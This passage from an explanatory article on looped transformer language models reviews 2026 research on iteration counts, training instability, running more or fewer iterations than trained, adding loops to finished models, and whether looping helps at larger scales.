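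They then tested mixture-of-experts models, in which each token uses only a small part of the parameters. The looped model stored 8 billion parameters, a quarter as many as an ordinary model with the same training and inference computation. It scored higher on DROP and GSM8K, matched the ordinary model on MATH500 and came fairly close on the other tests. This is the best evidence that looping keeps its advantage on calculation beyond a few billion parameters. But models usually write out their working on GSM8K, so the result doesn't show how much they can compute without writing it out.

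### From 32 iterations to two

Huginn averaged 32 iterations in training, and Ouro ended with four. Nanbeige4.2-3B and Loopie, a mixture-of-experts model from July 2026, use only two iterations.

Diminishing returns are one reason to stop looping early. By Schwethelm and colleagues' formula, the second pass through a block is equivalent to adding 0.38 of a new block, and the eighth pass to adding only 0.16, though both passes take the same compute.

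Size alone doesn't explain the fall in iterations, since Nanbeige4.2-3B is smaller than Huginn. The newer models also have many more layers in the loop, so they need fewer iterations to reach the same depth.

Mixture-of-experts models may also benefit more from looping than models with ordinary layers. Sukthanker and Cameron (2026), in *There Is No Free Loop*, cite the Loopie work as finding that looped mixture-of-experts models beat standard ones with the same pretraining compute. They also cite a study in which looping helped with computation, parameters and cache memory all held equal. The looped models in that study had narrower layers and more experts, which suggests that part of the penalty Schwethelm and colleagues measured comes from using ordinary layers.

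### Why more iterations make training unstable

A loop applies the same operation to its own output, so a small tendency to enlarge the state compounds. Prairie and colleagues write one iteration as

$$h_{t+1} = A h_t + B e + R(h_t, e)$$

where *h* is the state, *e* the processed input and *R* the contribution of the transformer layers. To see when the state grows without limit, they drop *R* and look at *A*, which determines how much of the old state carries over.

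Suppose the state is a single number that starts at 0, and each iteration multiplies it by *A* and adds 1:

| *A* | After 4 iterations | After 8 | After 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 3.4 | 5.7 | 9.7 |
| 1 | 4 | 8 | 32 |
| 1.1 | 4.6 | 11.4 | 201 |

After four iterations the three states are still similar, but after 32 the third is 20 times the first. A value of *A* that works in a model with few iterations can therefore make a model with many unstable. In a real model *A* is a matrix, and the equivalent condition is that its spectral radius stays below 1. The spectral radius is the largest factor per iteration by which repeatedly applying *A* can stretch a vector in the long run.

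Huginn's design does not constrain *A* during training. In models of this type, Prairie and colleagues found that failed runs had learned an *A* with a spectral radius of 1 or more, while successful runs stayed below 1. They then built Parcae so that *A* multiplies each number in the state by its own factor, always between 0 and 1. Parcae trained successfully at all five learning rates tested, which spanned a fivefold range, while the older design did so only at the lowest.

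The analysis ignores the transformer layers, which can also enlarge the state. But constraining *A* was enough to make training succeed in a 140-million-parameter model where it had failed, so the explanation is probably right for this design. It is harder to apply to Ouro, whose loss kept spiking at eight iterations, because Ouro doesn't feed the input back in at each iteration and so has no learned matrix of this kind to constrain. Nobody has shown that Parcae's remedy would let a model of Ouro's size or larger train with 32 iterations.

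### Running past the trained number

If extra iterations kept helping after training, a researcher could use one small model to imitate ever deeper ones. In Parcae, the benefit levels off near the average number of iterations used in training, at all four sizes from 140 million to 1.3 billion parameters. The error after *T* iterations follows

$$\text{error}(T) = \text{error}_{\infty} + Z e^{-zT/\mu}$$

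where μ is that average. A model trained with an average of 12 iterations thus needs about three times as many as one trained with four to come equally close to its best result. The number of iterations a model needs is therefore largely a product of its training, as Zhang and colleagues found for lists of shuffles.

The effect of running more iterations than the model was trained with varies by task. On Viakhirev and colleagues' logic-circuit questions, Ouro 2.6B scored 53% with one iteration, peaked at 64% with the trained four and scored 58% with 32. Ouro's accuracy fell much more sharply on olympiad problems, roughly halving at eight iterations. This may be because a written solution contains many tokens, so small errors at each one can add up, whereas the circuit questions need only one token.

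Using fewer iterations can also fail. Ciccone, Taati and Jeddi (2026) note in *LoopFormer* that looped models trained with a fixed number of iterations usually do badly with any other number. At each iteration, their model also receives two numbers, its position in the computation and the size of the next step. They also train short runs to end in the same state as the full run. This lets the user choose any number of iterations up to the trained maximum of eight, but it doesn't extend that maximum.

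Their figures also show that sharing weights worsens perplexity at equal computation. Three layers run eight times reached a perplexity of 10.28 with this training and 10.91 without it, while 24 different layers reached 9.49. Even an ordinary 12-layer model, with half the computation, reached 9.98. On ten language tests, however, LoopFormer came within about half a point of the 24-layer model (44.8% against 45.3%).

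### Adding a loop to a finished model

The test of whether repeated layers add useful reasoning steps that requires the least compute is to repeat some layers of an already trained model. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) did this with seven model families in *Training-Free Looped Transformers*, without changing any weights.

Simply running the middle layers again usually made the models worse. Suppose a block changes a number in the state from 0 to 6. Running it again might take the number to about 12, a value the next layers never received in training. Chen and colleagues instead used damping, as in the square-root example. With *K* passes, each pass makes 1/*K* of the change the block calculates. With two passes, the first moves the number halfway, to 3, and the second recalculates the change from there and makes half of it. The number still ends near 6, but the second step takes account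 of the first.

Their final method blends the result with the block's ordinary output. This raised Qwen3-4B-Instruct's score on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, by 2.6 points. The largest gain for Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct, a mixture-of-experts model with 30 billion parameters, was 1.1 points.

These headline figures come from different benchmarks, so they don't show that the benefit halves with size. On the two benchmarks for which the paper gives both models' scores, the pattern is mixed:

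| | Gain at 4 billion parameters | Gain at 30 billion |
|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| GPQA-Main (graduate-level science) | 2.0 | 0.2 |

GPQA-Main has only 448 questions, so these gains amount to nine questions and one question, respectively. The comparison may also favour the smaller model. The researchers say its results come from the best configuration for each model family, but they fixed the 30-billion-parameter model's settings before testing it.

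The gains also don't show that the models took extra reasoning steps. The damped loop is meant to reach the same state as one pass through the block, only more accurately. The benefits were also largest on tests that rely heavily on knowledge, whereas models trained with a loop gain most on calculation. Chen and colleagues found that the effect also depended on how many layers were repeated. In a 1.7-billion-parameter model, repeating four middle layers raised the average score by 0.6 points, repeating six lowered it by 0.8 points, and repeating all 28 lowered it by 28 points.

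In October 2026, Sukthanker and Cameron tried a training-free loop on Qwen3-8B and found no statistically significant gain. The model's score rose from 89.4% to 91.4% on GSM8K and from 76.0% to 76.6% on MATH500. The test used a mid-sized model and different benchmarks, so it doesn't directly contradict the earlier results, but it does show that the method doesn't dependably improve mathematical reasoning. An ordinary 14-billion-parameter model scored 80.2% on MATH500 and took only about 1.3 times as long as the looped model.

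### Learning a loop late in training

Sukthanker and Cameron also let models learn to use a loop while further training turned them from base models into reasoning models. They compared each with a twin that had the same training but no loop. These are average scores on GSM8K and MATH500 after 100 million tokens:

| Parameters | Without the loop | With the loop |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 billion | 44.2% | 48.3% |
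| 4 billion | 82.7% | 82.3% |
| 9 billion | 86.5% | 85.9% |

Only the smallest model gained from looping. The larger models had less room to improve on these tests, but they still didn't gain when the researchers added harder tests after longer training. The 4-billion-parameter model scored 59.7% with or without the loop. The 9-billion-parameter model scored 67.6% without it and 66.3% with it, in a single training run. From the difference between these two sizes, the researchers estimated that the loop's extra computation should add about 2.5 points, but their measurement for the 4-billion-parameter model was precise enough to rule out a gain that large.

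The larger models had fewer training tokens per parameter in which to learn the loop, although the longer training gave the 4-billion-parameter model about as many per parameter as the smallest one had received. That may still have been too few in absolute terms. Earlier projects that successfully converted models with one to two billion parameters into looped ones used about 50 to 84 billion tokens, over 100 times as many. Sukthanker and Cameron therefore show that large models don't benefit from a loop learned with this little training, but leave open what more training would do.

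Part of the smallest model's gain also came from finishing more of its answers rather than from better reasoning. The model often ran out of space before it finished, and the loop made this less frequent. Without a loop, a rule that cut the reasoning short and made the model answer raised its score to 54%, above the 48% that the looped model scored without the rule. When both models had the rule, and the ordinary one could use any answer length that took no more computation than the looped one, the looped model still led by 57.3% to 54.8%.

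The Chinese company Z.ai announced a much larger looped model, GLM-5.4, on 23 November 2026. It has about 750 billion parameters and runs 28 of its existing layers twice. Z.ai reports testing the method at 30 billion parameters and acknowledges that looped models trained from scratch still lag behind. There are no independent results yet. Even a clear gain at 30 billion parameters wouldn't establish one at 750 billion, since Sukthanker and Cameron's gain vanished between 0.8 and 4 billion. Isolating the loop's effect would require comparing GLM-5.4 with the same model after equal training without the loop.

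### Small-model results in doubt

These findings cast doubt on any forecast that treats repeated layers as equal to new ones. For text prediction, four passes through a block are about as useful as two separate blocks, and a looped model's accuracy on calculation doesn't extend far beyond the number of iterations it was trained with. A small looped model may still have the same general strengths and weaknesses as a deeper model, since the division between facts and calculation has been consistent so far. But its depth in layers is a poor guide to which larger model it resembles.

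The claim that looped models handle extra depth better than stacks of different layers is also less secure than it looked. Viakhirev and colleagues trained small models with the same total depth but different numbers of iterations, then ran them for more iterations. At eight iterations, a model trained with four is running twice as many as it was trained on, while a model trained with one is running eight times as many and is much further from its training conditions. When the researchers compared models that had exceeded their training by the same factor, the advantage of looping disappeared on logic circuits and shrank on following pointers. Both tasks resemble the artificial ones on which small looped models have looked most impressive.
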